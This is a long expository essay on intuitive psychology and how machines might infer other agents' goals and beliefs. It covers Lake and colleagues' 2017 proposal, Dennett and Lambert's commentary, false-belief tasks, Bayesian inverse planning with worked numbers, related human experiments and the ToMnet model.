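# Intuitive Psychology, Social Emulation and Articulation: How Machines Could Understand Other Agents

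## Where does the question come from, and what do its terms mean?

Intuitive psychology is the everyday ability to explain and predict what agents do from their goals, beliefs and perceptions. An agent here is anything whose behaviour people can usefully explain by the goals it pursues, such as a person, a dog, a robot, a chess program or a video game character. Philosophers often call this ability "folk psychology", while psychologists call it "theory of mind", a term that Premack and Woodruff coined in 1978, according to Leslie (1994). The latter term is contentious, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* explains, because it seems to presuppose that people understand one another by applying a theory. A rival school holds that people use their own minds as models of other people's.

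In 2017, Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued in *Building machines that learn and think like people* that machines will need something like this ability to learn as people do. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with 27 short commentaries by other researchers and a response from Lake and colleagues. In one commentary, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Enoch Lambert liked the proposal but doubted that it captured what is unique to people. They asked whether human social skills come from richer models of other minds, models of a new kind, or a stronger ability to learn models.

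### Two minutes of Frostbite

The running example in the 2017 article is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game. The player controls Frostbite Bailey, who has to build an igloo before time runs out. He collects its pieces by jumping onto ice floes that drift left and right. A floe yields a piece only while it is white, and it turns blue once he has landed on it. Fish are worth extra points. Snow geese, polar bears and the water can kill him.

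Suppose that someone who has never played watches an experienced player for a couple of minutes and sees him steer Bailey away from the birds. She concludes that birds are dangerous, though she has never touched one or seen one kill Bailey. According to Lake and colleagues, she assumes the player wants a good score, asks what he would have to believe for his detours to make sense, and finds that a belief in dangerous birds explains them best. They leave implicit that she must also assume the player knows the game. If he were a beginner, she would learn from his detours what he fears, but little about birds.

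The contrast was with the deep Q-network, a neural network that a team led by Volodymyr Mnih had trained on 49 Atari games. It receives the screen's pixels and the score, and learns by trial and error which joystick actions tend to raise it. After about 924 hours of play on Frostbite, it scored less than a tenth of what a professional game tester managed after two hours of practice. Later variants did much better, and one reached 172% of the tester's score, but that variant was still playing almost at random after five hours. Such a network has no way to watch another player and work out the reasons for his actions, so it learns that birds are dangerous only by losing lives to them.

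The 2017 article offered only thin evidence that people learn so much from watching. Two of its authors watched expert play on YouTube for two minutes, then matched or beat the tester's score after at most 15 to 20 minutes of practice. They called the experiment informal. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), including two of the main article's four authors, then ran a proper experiment in *Human Learning in Atari*. They recruited people online who had not played Frostbite before and compared the scores of their first games.

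| Before or during the first game | People | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| No help, and a blurred screen that hid what the creatures were | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched another player for 86 seconds | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the original instruction manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

Watching a video of another player for a minute and a half roughly tripled the first score, even though that player was only somewhat better than most of the other participants. Blurring the screen made no detectable difference. So knowing what birds are like outside the game hardly helps, and a newcomer has to learn from the game itself, or from someone who plays it, that the birds in it are harmful.

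It is harder to say what the watchers learned from the video. They might have copied the player's moves, though Tsividis and colleagues think this unlikely because the manual helped too. They tentatively suggest that people used the information to build a model of how the game works. But the readers and the watchers were different people, so even if the readers built a model from the manual, the watchers may not have built one from the video. Watchers who did could have relied on what happened on the screen, without considering what the player wanted or believed. The experiment shows that people learn quickly from others, but it doesn't establish that they use intuitive psychology to do so, although that is a plausible interpretation.

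### Sally, Anne and the case for a model

The argument for intuitive psychology rests on infant research as well as a video game. Lake and colleagues point out that infants already expect agents to have goals and to pursue them efficiently within their constraints. From about three months, infants begin to distinguish agents that hinder others from neutral ones. Researchers broadly agree on these findings but disagree about the mental processes behind them. Infants might rely on a collection of cues, such as a rule that whoever blocks another's path is bad.

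Lake and colleagues test the idea on a small scene. Agent A moves towards a box and agent B gets in the way, so B looks like a nuisance. Now suppose that the box holds something harmful and A does not know it. The same movement has become a kindness. If A knows and wants the thing anyway, B is being paternalistic, and if A was a villain from the start, blocking him may be a good deed. Each change calls for another exception to the rule, and the exceptions soon pile up. An observer who represents what A wants and what A believes gets all the verdicts from one model. (Researchers have built such models by inverse planning: inferring goals and beliefs by asking which of them would have led a roughly rational planner to the observed actions.)

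Beliefs are the difficult part, because an observer can often predict behaviour without considering them. If a man wants his coat and it is in the cupboard, he will usually go to the cupboard, and an observer needs to know only where the coat is to predict this. In 1983 Wimmer and Perner devised the false-belief task to get around this problem. In its best-known version, a child watches two puppets, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to another. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The right answer is the first place, and a child can reach it only by keeping track of what Sally believes separately from what is true. Children begin to pass at around four, while most three-year-olds point to the toy's real location.

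Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, gave the task to three groups of children. The pass rate was 85% for typically developing four-year-olds, 86% for children with Down syndrome, and only 20% for autistic children. The autistic children were about twelve years old and had a higher average IQ than the children with Down syndrome (82 against 64), so the task does not simply measure general intelligence. Failure still has more than one possible explanation. Leslie has argued that three-year-olds already have the concept of belief and fail because they cannot yet suppress the default answer, which is the toy's real location.

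Lake and colleagues argued that a full account of intuitive psychology has to include representations of agency, goals, efficiency and the relations between agents. They did not insist that engineers build these into a machine by hand, since it might start from a simple bias, such as a tendency to notice things that move other things, and learn the rest. But they doubted that the concepts would arise in a network trained only to predict. With enormous amounts of data, they conceded, such a network might approximate an infant's judgements without learning anything general about goals, and it would then struggle if the setting changed or the agent had new aims. In their response to the commentators, they said more bluntly that genuine intuitive psychology was unlikely to emerge from gradient-based learning (the gradual adjustment of a network's connections to reduce its errors) in a fairly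 generic network. They were writing in 2017, when by their own account nobody had yet applied deep networks to theory-of-mind problems.

### What Dennett and Lambert asked

Dennett and Lambert objected that most of this is also true of animals. Apes know which branches are too weak to hold them, and birds build the nests of their species without having seen one built. Octopuses have competent expectations about their prey and about cause and effect. All of these animals must have something like implicit models of what matters in their lives, including other creatures. A machine with the proposed ingredients might therefore reach only the level of a clever animal. Lake and colleagues had already said that people share these core domains of knowledge partly with other animals, so the two sides largely agree on the facts and disagree about how much remains to be explained once the abilities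 shared with animals are accounted for.

For the rest, Dennett and Lambert looked to social learning. They cited experiments in which children differed from chimpanzees mainly in social knowledge, and pointed to human forms of imitation and children's readiness to learn from teachers. Imitation and teaching let people draw on knowledge that no individual could assemble alone. This left the mechanisms inside the head unexplained, and they named three candidates.

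The first is that people have enriched models, so a child's intuitive psychology is the same kind as an ape's but has more in it. The second is that people have new models, built on principles that animal models lack, and here Dennett and Lambert mention social emulation and articulation. The third is that people are better at acquiring and improving models of every sort, including models of other minds. Lake and colleagues call this learning to learn, which means getting better at acquiring new models because of what one has learned before. For example, someone who has played a few video games starts Frostbite already suspecting that most things on the screen will either earn points or kill the player, and only needs to find out which do which.

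An engineer would do different work depending on the answer. If the difference lies in enriched models, the engineer would add detail to existing designs. If it lies in models of a new kind, the engineer would have to invent them. If it lies in learning to learn, the engineer might do best to set other minds aside for a while and improve learning in general. More than one of these could be true, and Dennett and Lambert expected some combination. They thought it most promising to connect the human ways of learning from others with learning to learn. They did not argue for this at length, and gave much of their space to a different worry, that people would hand responsibility to machines that have no interests of their own.

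Lake and colleagues had asked nearly the same question about language. Near the end of their article, they list what might have to be added to the infant's abilities for language to develop: perhaps recursion, the reuse of symbols, or the capacity to understand and share others' intentions. They then ask whether the addition is something new or just more of what infants already have.

### What the authors answered

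In their response, Lake and colleagues admitted that their article had largely left out the role of social learning. They agreed that it is essential to human cognition, both for individuals, who need less data when others help them, and for societies, which accumulate knowledge over generations. They now said that solving Frostbite also involves watching someone play or listening to someone explain, and cited the experiment with the video and the manual. They defended the omission on practical grounds, saying that they had picked ingredients researchers could hope to implement within a few years and did not know where to begin with sociocultural learning.

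They conceded less on language. Other commentators had accused them of neglecting what people learn from being told things. They replied that they fully accepted the importance of such learning, but that the abilities infants have before they speak are the foundation, and that researchers who understand those first will be better placed to understand language. They gave a similar answer to the charge that their models stop at the level of animals, saying that early intuitive theories may later grow into reflective understanding, partly through language, as the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke had already proposed.

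They did not choose among the three candidates, and they did not take up the words "emulation" and "articulation".

### Two undefined words

Those words occur only once in Dennett and Lambert's commentary, in an eight-word parenthesis, and neither author defines them. The meanings that follow are working readings. They fit the surrounding text and established usage in psychology, but Dennett and Lambert may have meant something else.

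Emulation is the easier of the two terms to misunderstand. In everyday English, to emulate someone is to want to be like them, as a young pianist emulates a famous one. In computing, an emulator is a program that reproduces the workings of another machine; the two authors who tried Frostbite played it on one. By extension, people speak of emulating a brain or a mind, meaning running a copy of it. The nearest idea in psychology is simulation theory, the view of the rival school mentioned above. It holds that a person predicts somebody else by running pretend beliefs and desires through her own mind. None of these is the sense that matters for learning from others.

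Developmental psychologists use "emulation" for a way of learning that they contrast with imitation. Imitation is copying another agent's actions, while emulation is working out the result or goal the agent was after and reaching it by one's own means. In Frostbite, an imitator would make the expert's jumps in the expert's order and would land in the water unless the floes were in the same places. An emulator understands that the goal is to finish the igloo and picks her own route across the ice.

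Machine learning has counterparts to both imitation and emulation. Behaviour cloning trains a system to output the action a demonstrator took in the same situation, which is close to imitation. Actor-mimic, a program that Lake and colleagues discuss, learned 13 Atari games by matching the choices or internal states of an expert network, with about 18.5 hours of experience per game. It then learned new games in one or two million frames, where an untrained network might need four or five million, but it was still far slower than a person. Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to emulation, because the system estimates from an agent's behaviour the reward that the agent is pursuing, and can then pursue that reward in its own way.

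However, Dennett and Lambert wrote of *social* emulation, just after singling out the human forms of imitation, so a reading that left out faithful copying would fit their text badly. The working definition here is therefore broader than the textbook contrast. Social emulation means learning from others by inferring what they were trying to do, and choosing whom to copy, what to copy and how closely. Sometimes it makes sense to copy every movement, for instance when a skilled person does something whose purpose the learner cannot yet see.

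As a working definition, articulation means putting what one knows, and the reasons for one's own or another's actions, into words that another agent can use. Dennett and Lambert may have meant a more private process. They write that people turn their practical competence into reflective comprehension, which animals without language probably cannot do, and this could be called articulation even if it were never shared. An advantage of the working definition is that researchers can test it by checking whether the listener does better.

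It also requires more than a good model. Lake and colleagues say that a person can rely on a model of intuitive physics, the everyday grasp of how objects move, with no insight into its workings, much as people recognise faces without knowing how. The same could hold for a model of other people. A speaker who does offer a reason may offer the wrong one. A faithful explanation is a stated reason that names what in fact produced the behaviour, and an explanation can sound right or prove useful without being faithful.

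Lake and colleagues imagine eleven alternative goals for a Frostbite player, one of which is to teach a friend to play as efficiently as possible. The manual in the experiment shows how much written instructions can help a beginner, but it was correct and came from people who knew the whole game. Most people teach with less complete and less reliable knowledge. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021) describes an experiment closer to this, in which people worked out new video games for themselves and then told the next group of players what they had understood so far.

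## How can a machine infer goals and beliefs from what an agent does?

The simplest way to make a machine interpret agents is to give it a list of cues, each linking something visible to a conclusion. For example, if something starts moving by itself, it is an agent, and if a woman reaches for a cup, she wants it. Cues take little computation, and people rely on some of them. According to Lake and colleagues, infants recognise agents partly by their eyes, by the way living bodies move and by their ability to start moving from rest, although infants can also recognise agents without these cues.

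Cues are not enough to interpret the scene from the previous section, where agent B stops agent A from reaching a box. Whether B is hindering A or protecting him depends on what the two agents know and want, and B's movement does not show that.

The alternative is a generative model, which describes how the observed data come about. For agents, it describes how wants and beliefs lead to actions. An observer can run such a model forwards to predict what an agent will do, or work backwards from an action to the wants and beliefs that would have led to it. Lake and colleagues compare this to the physics engine in a video game, the software that works out how objects fall and collide. A programmer who makes a block heavier needn't write a new rule for towers of heavy blocks. Similarly, an observer can change A's belief about the box in the model and work out what A would then do.

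### From a goal to an action

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, built a model of this kind for agents that walk through mazes. They first described the agent's situation as a Markov decision problem, a standard format for choices that unfold over time. It specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's available actions, how each action changes the state and the penalty for each action.

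In the mazes, the state consists of the positions of the agent, the walls and the possible goals. The agent can step to any of the eight neighbouring squares or stay where it is. A straight step costs 1, and a diagonal step, which is longer, costs √2. Staying put also costs 1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. The costs stop when it reaches its goal. Other activities fit the same format. In golf, for example, the state includes the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, and every shot costs 1.

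Once the goal is fixed, a planning program can work out the value of each action, which is minus the total cost the agent should expect to pay if it takes that action and then heads for the goal. A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest value. Real agents sometimes don't, so the model only makes better actions more probable:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

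The left side is the probability of the action given the goal, and ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one computes the right side for every available action and divides each result by their sum. β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at high values it almost always picks the best one.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor between two boxes, three steps from each, and can only step left or right. Let β be 1, and let the value of a step be minus the distance that remains after it. If the agent wants what is in the left box, a step left leaves two steps to go and a step right leaves four, so the values are −2 and −4. The agent steps left with probability exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)), which is 0.88. If it wants what is in the right box, it steps left with probability 0.12.

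### From an action back to a goal

The observer sees the step and wants to know the goal, so she needs the probabilities the other way round. Bayes' rule provides them:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability that the observer gave to the goal before the agent moved. If she has no idea which box the agent wants, each has a prior of 0.50. When the agent steps left, the left box gets 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44 and the right box gets 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.06. Dividing 0.44 by the sum of the two gives the left box a probability of 0.88. This becomes her new prior, and after a second step left the same calculation gives 0.98.

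How much she learns from a step depends on how reliable she takes the agent to be. The first step would raise the probability that the agent wants the left box from 0.50 to only 0.55 with β = 0.1, but to more than 0.99 with β = 3. How much she learns also depends on the surroundings. If the only way to the right box began with a detour to the left, a step left would make sense for either goal, so she would learn little from it. If she relied on a cue such as "agents want what they move towards", she would get this case wrong.

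### Adding beliefs

So far, the observer has assumed that the agent knows where everything is. Without this assumption, the observer models the agent as planning from its beliefs about the world, which depend on what it has seen.

Suppose somebody moves a bar of chocolate from the left box to the right one. The agent knows there is also an apple in the left box. The observer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the agent wants the chocolate and a 0.2 probability that it wants the apple. If the agent was away during the move, she thinks there is a 0.9 probability that it still believes the chocolate is on the left. If it was watching, she lowers that to 0.05 rather than 0, because it may not have been paying attention. The agent then takes one step left.

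For an agent that missed the move, the explanation "wants the chocolate and wrongly believes it is on the left" gets 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.63. The explanation "wants the apple" gets 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.18, and "wants the chocolate, knows where it is and stepped the wrong way" gets 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.01. Dividing each value by the sum of the three gives the middle column below. The right column repeats the calculation with 0.05 in place of 0.9.

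| Explanation of the step left | Agent missed the move | Agent saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the chocolate, wrongly believes it is on the left | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Wants the chocolate, knows it is on the right, stepped the wrong way | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Wants the apple | 0.21 | 0.58 |

So the same step may be best explained by a mistaken belief or by a different desire, depending on what the agent saw earlier. The observer has to infer the belief and the desire together from the action, whereas a child in the Sally-Anne false-belief task has to predict an action from a belief.

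A second step left nearly rules out the explanation that the agent stepped the wrong way. If the agent saw the move, the probability of that explanation falls from 0.30 to 0.05. But the odds between the other two explanations stay at five to one in favour of the apple, however far the agent walks, because both predict the same walk. To tell them apart, the observer needs a different kind of evidence, such as how the agent reacts when it opens the box.

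*Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (Ong, Soh and colleagues, 2019) describes models that add such reactions. In them, an outcome leads to an emotion that depends on what the agent wanted and expected, and the emotion leads to a facial expression. Suppose an agent that expected chocolate is eight times as likely to look disappointed as one that came for the apple. If the agent looks disappointed, odds of five to one that it came for the apple become odds of eight to five that it mistakenly expected chocolate.

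### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in a similar way. In their first experiment, they showed 16 people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) subject pool short animations of a dot moving across a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three goals, A, B or C, with a wall in the way. Participants were told that the dot was a member of an intelligent alien species. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

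Some walls had a gap. When an alien walked around one of these walls, participants judged goal B less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same walk left A and B about equally likely. So participants took into account a route the alien could have taken but didn't.

In a second experiment, 16 other participants saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make one to four journeys and predicted how it would travel from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning, which differed in what a goal could be, and with a simple rule based only on the last move. The figures below are correlations with the average human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

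| Model | Goal during the walk | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal that can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because on most paths the last step points to the goal. It failed when the last step fitted two goals equally well. After an alien had gone round a wall with a gap, people still rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B at such moments, while the rule predicted almost equal ratings. It also failed in the third experiment, where people who saw an alien make a detour through the same square from several starting points expected it to make that detour again.

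No version of the model performed best in all three experiments. The researchers also fitted β and the other settings to the ratings in each experiment, though they checked the fit on held-out ratings. The results are therefore good evidence that people compare an agent's whole path with the efficient routes to each goal, but weaker evidence about how people represent the goals.

### The student and the food trucks

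The aliens could see the whole maze, so there was no need to infer what they believed. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed this simplification in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. There are three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and round a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

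People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he set out believing the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. A rule that selects the goal from the things an agent moves towards could not produce this answer, because the Mexican truck never appears in the scene.

The model gets there by following the student's perception, belief and choice in turn. For a single action, its form is:

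P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The right side is easiest to read from the end. The observer starts with a prior over what the student might believe and want and how the world might be. She then works out what he can see, which is everything in his line of sight. He combines what he sees with his old belief by Bayes' rule. Finally, he chooses an action by the exponential formula given earlier, except that he plans based on his own belief. His situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process because he observes only part of the state.

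In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 scenarios. In the second, which was harder, 176 people recruited online had to use an agent's walk to infer where three food carts stood. They knew how much he liked each cart, but they could not see the carts' positions, and either of the two he liked most might be closed. If he looks into the north hall, walks on to the west hall and then returns north to eat, the best explanation is that his favourite cart is in the west but closed, and that his second choice is in the north.

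Baker and colleagues again compared the full model with simpler ones:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues without mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that cannot represent mistaken beliefs did badly on beliefs, as expected, but it also did worse on desires. An observer who doesn't realise that the student hoped to find the Mexican truck can't explain why he went round the building, and so misjudges what he likes. This supports the claim that people infer beliefs and desires together.

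In the first experiment, the movement cues predicted people's judgments about beliefs as well as the full model did, which challenges the view that people need a model of minds to make such judgments. But the researchers had fitted the cues to the human ratings with ten adjustable weights, and most of the resulting predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each. For the hidden carts, they fitted 48 weights, and the cues still did much worse than the full model. So cues can reproduce some of these judgments in one setting, but they must be refitted for the next and are less accurate even then.

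The hidden carts resemble the birds in Frostbite because an observer can learn a fact about the world from the behaviour of an agent who knows more. The second experiment shows that people can draw such inferences when asked, but it does not show that they do so unprompted while watching a video game.

### Rewards and costs

The model in which walking takes no effort did badly because effort reveals how much an agent wants something. The naive utility calculus, proposed by Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, puts this idea at the centre of intuitive psychology. It holds that people interpret a choice by assuming that the agent compared the options and took the one with the highest utility, meaning the reward minus the cost of getting it. The theory is called "naive" because people apply it in everyday life without having studied economics.

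Suppose a girl is two steps from a biscuit and six steps from a slice of cake, and the effort of each step offsets one unit of reward. If she walks to the cake, it must be worth at least four units more to her than the biscuit. If she takes the biscuit, an onlooker learns only that the cake is worth at most four units more to her, so she may still like cake better. The same action also takes more effort for some people than for others. A toddler who leaves a toy on a high shelf may not want it, or may be unable to climb. An onlooker who has seen her climb higher for something else can tell that she doesn't want the toy.

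Psychologists have long proposed some version of this principle, according to Liu and Spelke (2016). They write that by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires by assuming that agents plan to maximize utility. The origin of this ability is less clear. The idea appeals to engineers because it does a lot with one calculation, and Lake and colleagues suggest that other cognitive abilities could use the same one.

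### Agents who model agents

To decide whether B is hindering or protecting A in the box scene, the observer also has to consider what B thinks would be good for A. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to cases like this, where one agent helps or hinders another's attempt to get up a hill or open a box.

A simple way to express such social goals is to let B's utility be A's utility multiplied by a weight, which is positive if B wishes A well and negative if B wishes A ill. Suppose that B blocks A's way to the box. If B knows that the box holds a treat, the weight is probably negative, because blocking makes A worse off. If B knows that it holds something harmful, the weight is probably positive, because blocking makes A better off. The same calculation covers the case where B wrongly believes that the treat is poisonous, so that he means well but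 makes A worse off.

The observer now needs a model of B that contains a model of A. Lake and colleagues regard this as a difference from intuitive physics, because people can think about agents who think about other agents, whereas physical objects don't think about each other. Each layer multiplies the computation. Suppose every agent has ten possible goals. To predict an agent who ignores everyone else, a program has to solve one planning problem per goal, or ten in total. If the agent plans around a second agent, the program may have to consider ten goals of the second for each goal of the first, which makes a hundred problems. A further layer brings the total to a thousand, unless the program can reuse some of its results.

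Reasoning about beliefs takes a lot of computation even when they aren't nested. If a program allows only probabilities in steps of a tenth, a belief about three possibilities can take 66 forms. The hidden-cart experiment had 24 possible states, because the carts could stand in six arrangements and each of the two better carts could be open or closed. A belief about those states can take more than 92 million forms on the same scale. Baker and colleagues say that exact planning under partial observation is intractable in general. They used approximate methods, and say that modern ones can handle millions of states in some problems. They also suggest that neural networks could learn to produce quick approximate answers for routine cases.

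Their model had a single layer, in which an observer interprets an agent who does not interpret anyone else. They leave it open whether the approach could handle more elaborate thoughts. Their example is Harold, who believes that the morning star is less beautiful than the evening star, and much less beautiful than Julie wants him to think she is. Adults can follow this with a little effort. It is difficult for the model partly because the thoughts are nested and partly because a grid of squares and trucks cannot express their content.

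### People who plan badly

An obvious complaint about all these models is that people are not rational planners. They forget things, act on impulse and fail to think ahead. Psychologists have documented many ways in which human choices depart from maximising expected utility.

Baker and colleagues answer that their model describes how people interpret others, and that this description could be right even if those others are irrational. They think this may explain why experiments on human irrationality are so striking, because readers expect people to be more sensible. They also suspect that people plan well when they move through space to get food, since animals have faced that problem for a very long time.

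This is a good defence of the model as an account of human psychology. It is less useful for building a machine that judges people accurately, because a machine that overrates rationality as humans do will make the same errors. The food-truck study gives little guidance on this problem because its analysis left out five scenarios in which no rational agent would have behaved as the student did.

The parameter β allows for mistakes by treating them as random slips, each independent of the last, but many human mistakes have a pattern. A man might walk past a key, continue down a long corridor and find a locked door at the end. If he wanted to get in, the exponential formula would treat every step away from the key as a separate and rather improbable slip, so an observer using it would conclude that he had no interest in what was behind the door. A more natural explanation is that he wanted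 to get in and didn't think far enough ahead.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 by modelling agents as planners with limited search. Such an agent looks only some way ahead, acts on a partial plan and plans again when it gets stuck. An observer who uses this model can recognise the goal behind a failed attempt, but must also estimate how far ahead the agent looks, as well as what it wants.

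### The same behaviour from different minds

The more kinds of irrationality an observer allows for, the more explanations there are for any given action. Baker and colleagues open their article with a woman who walks down the street, then stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, may have changed her mind, or may have posted a letter and be heading to her next errand. Each of the three versions of inverse planning in their experiments favours one of these explanations.

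Infinitely many goals are compatible with any behaviour. An observer can always fit a path better by supposing that the agent meant to pass through each square on it. Bayes' rule gives some protection against this, because a goal with many stops has a lower prior. If a woman makes one detour past the post office, that is weak evidence of an errand there, but an errand becomes the better explanation if she goes past it every evening, whichever direction she comes from.

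Repeated observation does not always help, however, because β and the value appear in the exponential formula only as a product. Doubling β and halving every value leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the observer cannot tell an agent with strong desires and unreliable judgment from one with weak desires and reliable judgment unless she assumes a scale for either β or the values.

Reversing both signs doesn't change the behavior either. An agent midway between the two boxes that wants the left one, with β = 1, steps left with probability 0.88. An agent in the same position that wants the right box, but has β = −1 and so systematically prefers whatever is worst for its goal, also steps left with probability 0.88. The two agents would behave identically no matter how long anyone watched them.

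Nobody believes in the second agent, but its behaviour gives us no reason to reject it. Nor can we reject it as more complicated, because it differs from the first by only two minus signs. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that, in general, behaviour alone does not determine how to divide an agent into goals and a way of pursuing them, and that preferring the simplest division does not solve the problem.

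The choice between the two descriptions may not matter for prediction, because both give the same forecast. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help, since a friend who accepted the second description would carry the agent to the right-hand box. It also matters for inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine may then pursue whatever reward it has inferred.

In practice, observers handle this problem by assuming that agents mostly do what serves their ends, which amounts to assuming that β is positive. Baker and colleagues say that the inference requires strong prior knowledge about minds. Other evidence, such as a disappointed face or a spoken complaint, can narrow the possibilities, but only for an observer who already assumes something about how faces and words relate to desires. So a machine can't infer goals from behaviour without assumptions like these, and it will be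 wrong about an agent wherever the assumptions are wrong. The assumption that people roughly pursue what they want seems safe for someone crossing a campus to get lunch, but much less safe for someone with an addiction, who may act against their own wishes.

### Sheriffs, contract killers and shoppers

Even a correct inference about goals may miss what people most want to know. Three commentators on the article by Lake and colleagues discussed one of its pictures, in which one person is about to kill another. They wrote that a program that reasons about costs and rewards would probably conclude that the first person wants the second dead. That may be true, but a human viewer would see either an execution or a murder. A sheriff and a contract killer can have the same goal but differ in their role and the obligations that come with it. The commentators still welcomed the naive utility calculus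 for simpler matters, such as inferring what someone wants and how competent they are.

A defender of inverse planning can reply that one goal often serves another. The sheriff kills to carry out a sentence, and the contract killer kills to earn a fee. These further goals predict different behavior, since the sheriff should stop if a reprieve arrives and the contract killer should stop if the client withdraws the money. A model that included both hypotheses could therefore distinguish the two men. But someone would first have to supply it with the concepts of a sentence, a reprieve and a contract, and with an estimate of how often a person in a sheriff's uniform is really a sheriff. None of this follows from the principle that agents act efficiently.

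The philosopher Kristin Andrews (2012) makes the broader criticism, in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, that attributing beliefs and desires is only a small part of how people understand each other. More often, people consider others' personality, mood, emotions and past behaviour, or what someone in a given role ought to do. We don't need to consider a shopper's beliefs to expect her to go to the checkout before she leaves the store. Andrews thinks that people could predict behaviour correctly without attributing beliefs even in false-belief situations. An observer might, for example, expect Sally to look where she left the toy simply because people generally look for things where they left them.

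The maze and food-truck experiments can't settle this dispute because they excluded most of the information that Andrews considers important. In the third maze experiment, the researchers told participants to ignore what they had learned about earlier aliens. In the first food-truck experiment, they changed the agent's name and colour between scenarios so that participants wouldn't carry over an impression of him. These precautions make sense in a study of how people reason from movement alone, but they mean that the high correlations apply to strangers seen from above, with no job, reputation or known habits.

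The two views are compatible up to a point. A role or a habit can enter Bayes' rule through the prior, and a norm can enter as a penalty for breaking it. But with a strong enough prior, the planning model adds little to the prediction. A program that has learned what shoppers do will predict the walk to the checkout whether or not it can represent a desire to stay out of trouble. Inverse planning becomes useful when the shopper does something unexpected, such as turning back at the door, and an observer has to infer what she wants or has just remembered.

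## Can a machine learn how agents behave instead of being given a theory?

Every model described so far began with assumptions that a researcher wrote down, such as that agents plan, that walking takes effort, and that a person sees whatever is in her line of sight. A program could instead learn how agents tend to behave by watching many of them. Or, if it already has a way of choosing actions, it could use itself as the model and work out which goal would have led it to act as the other agent did. Both approaches save the designer a lot of work, but each introduces its own errors.

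### Learning from many agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a program called ToMnet, which watches agents on an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects and learns to predict what each agent will do. The researchers gave it no concept of a goal, a cost or a belief. It consists of three neural networks trained together.

The character network receives recordings of what an agent did on earlier grids. It turns each recording into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. After training, the total might reflect which object the agent prefers or how far it can see.

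The mental-state network receives the character summary and everything the agent has done on the current grid. It produces another list of numbers, which can reflect temporary facts, such as whether the agent has already walked past the blue object.

The prediction network receives both lists and the current state of the grid. It outputs a probability for each possible next move, a probability that the agent will eventually take each object, and a map of the squares the agent is likely to visit. During training, the program compares these predictions with what the agent then does and adjusts the connections in all three networks to reduce the error. Nobody specifies what the numbers in the lists should represent.

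Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this as learning to learn about new agents. The trained connections act like a prior, holding what the agents ToMnet has watched have in common, while the lists hold what sets the current agent apart. Dennett and Lambert asked whether people are simply better at learning models. ToMnet is therefore a narrow version of their idea, since it learns only models of agents.

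The easiest experiment makes the comparison with a prior exact. Each agent had fixed probabilities for its five possible actions (up, down, left, right and stay) and took no notice of its surroundings. In some populations the agents had strong habits, while in others they varied their actions more. Because the researchers drew the probabilities from a known distribution, an ideal observer can calculate what to expect:

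P(next action is left) = (α + n) / (5α + N)

In the formula, N is the number of actions the observer has seen from this agent, n is how many of them were steps left, and α describes the population and is low when its agents have strong habits. Before seeing any actions, the observer gives a step left a probability of 0.20. Seeing one step left raises this to 0.96 if α is 0.01, but only to 0.25 if α is 3. Nobody gave ToMnet the formula, but after training on 1,000 agents from one population, it came close to the ideal answers for new agents from that population. It did less well on agents from other populations.

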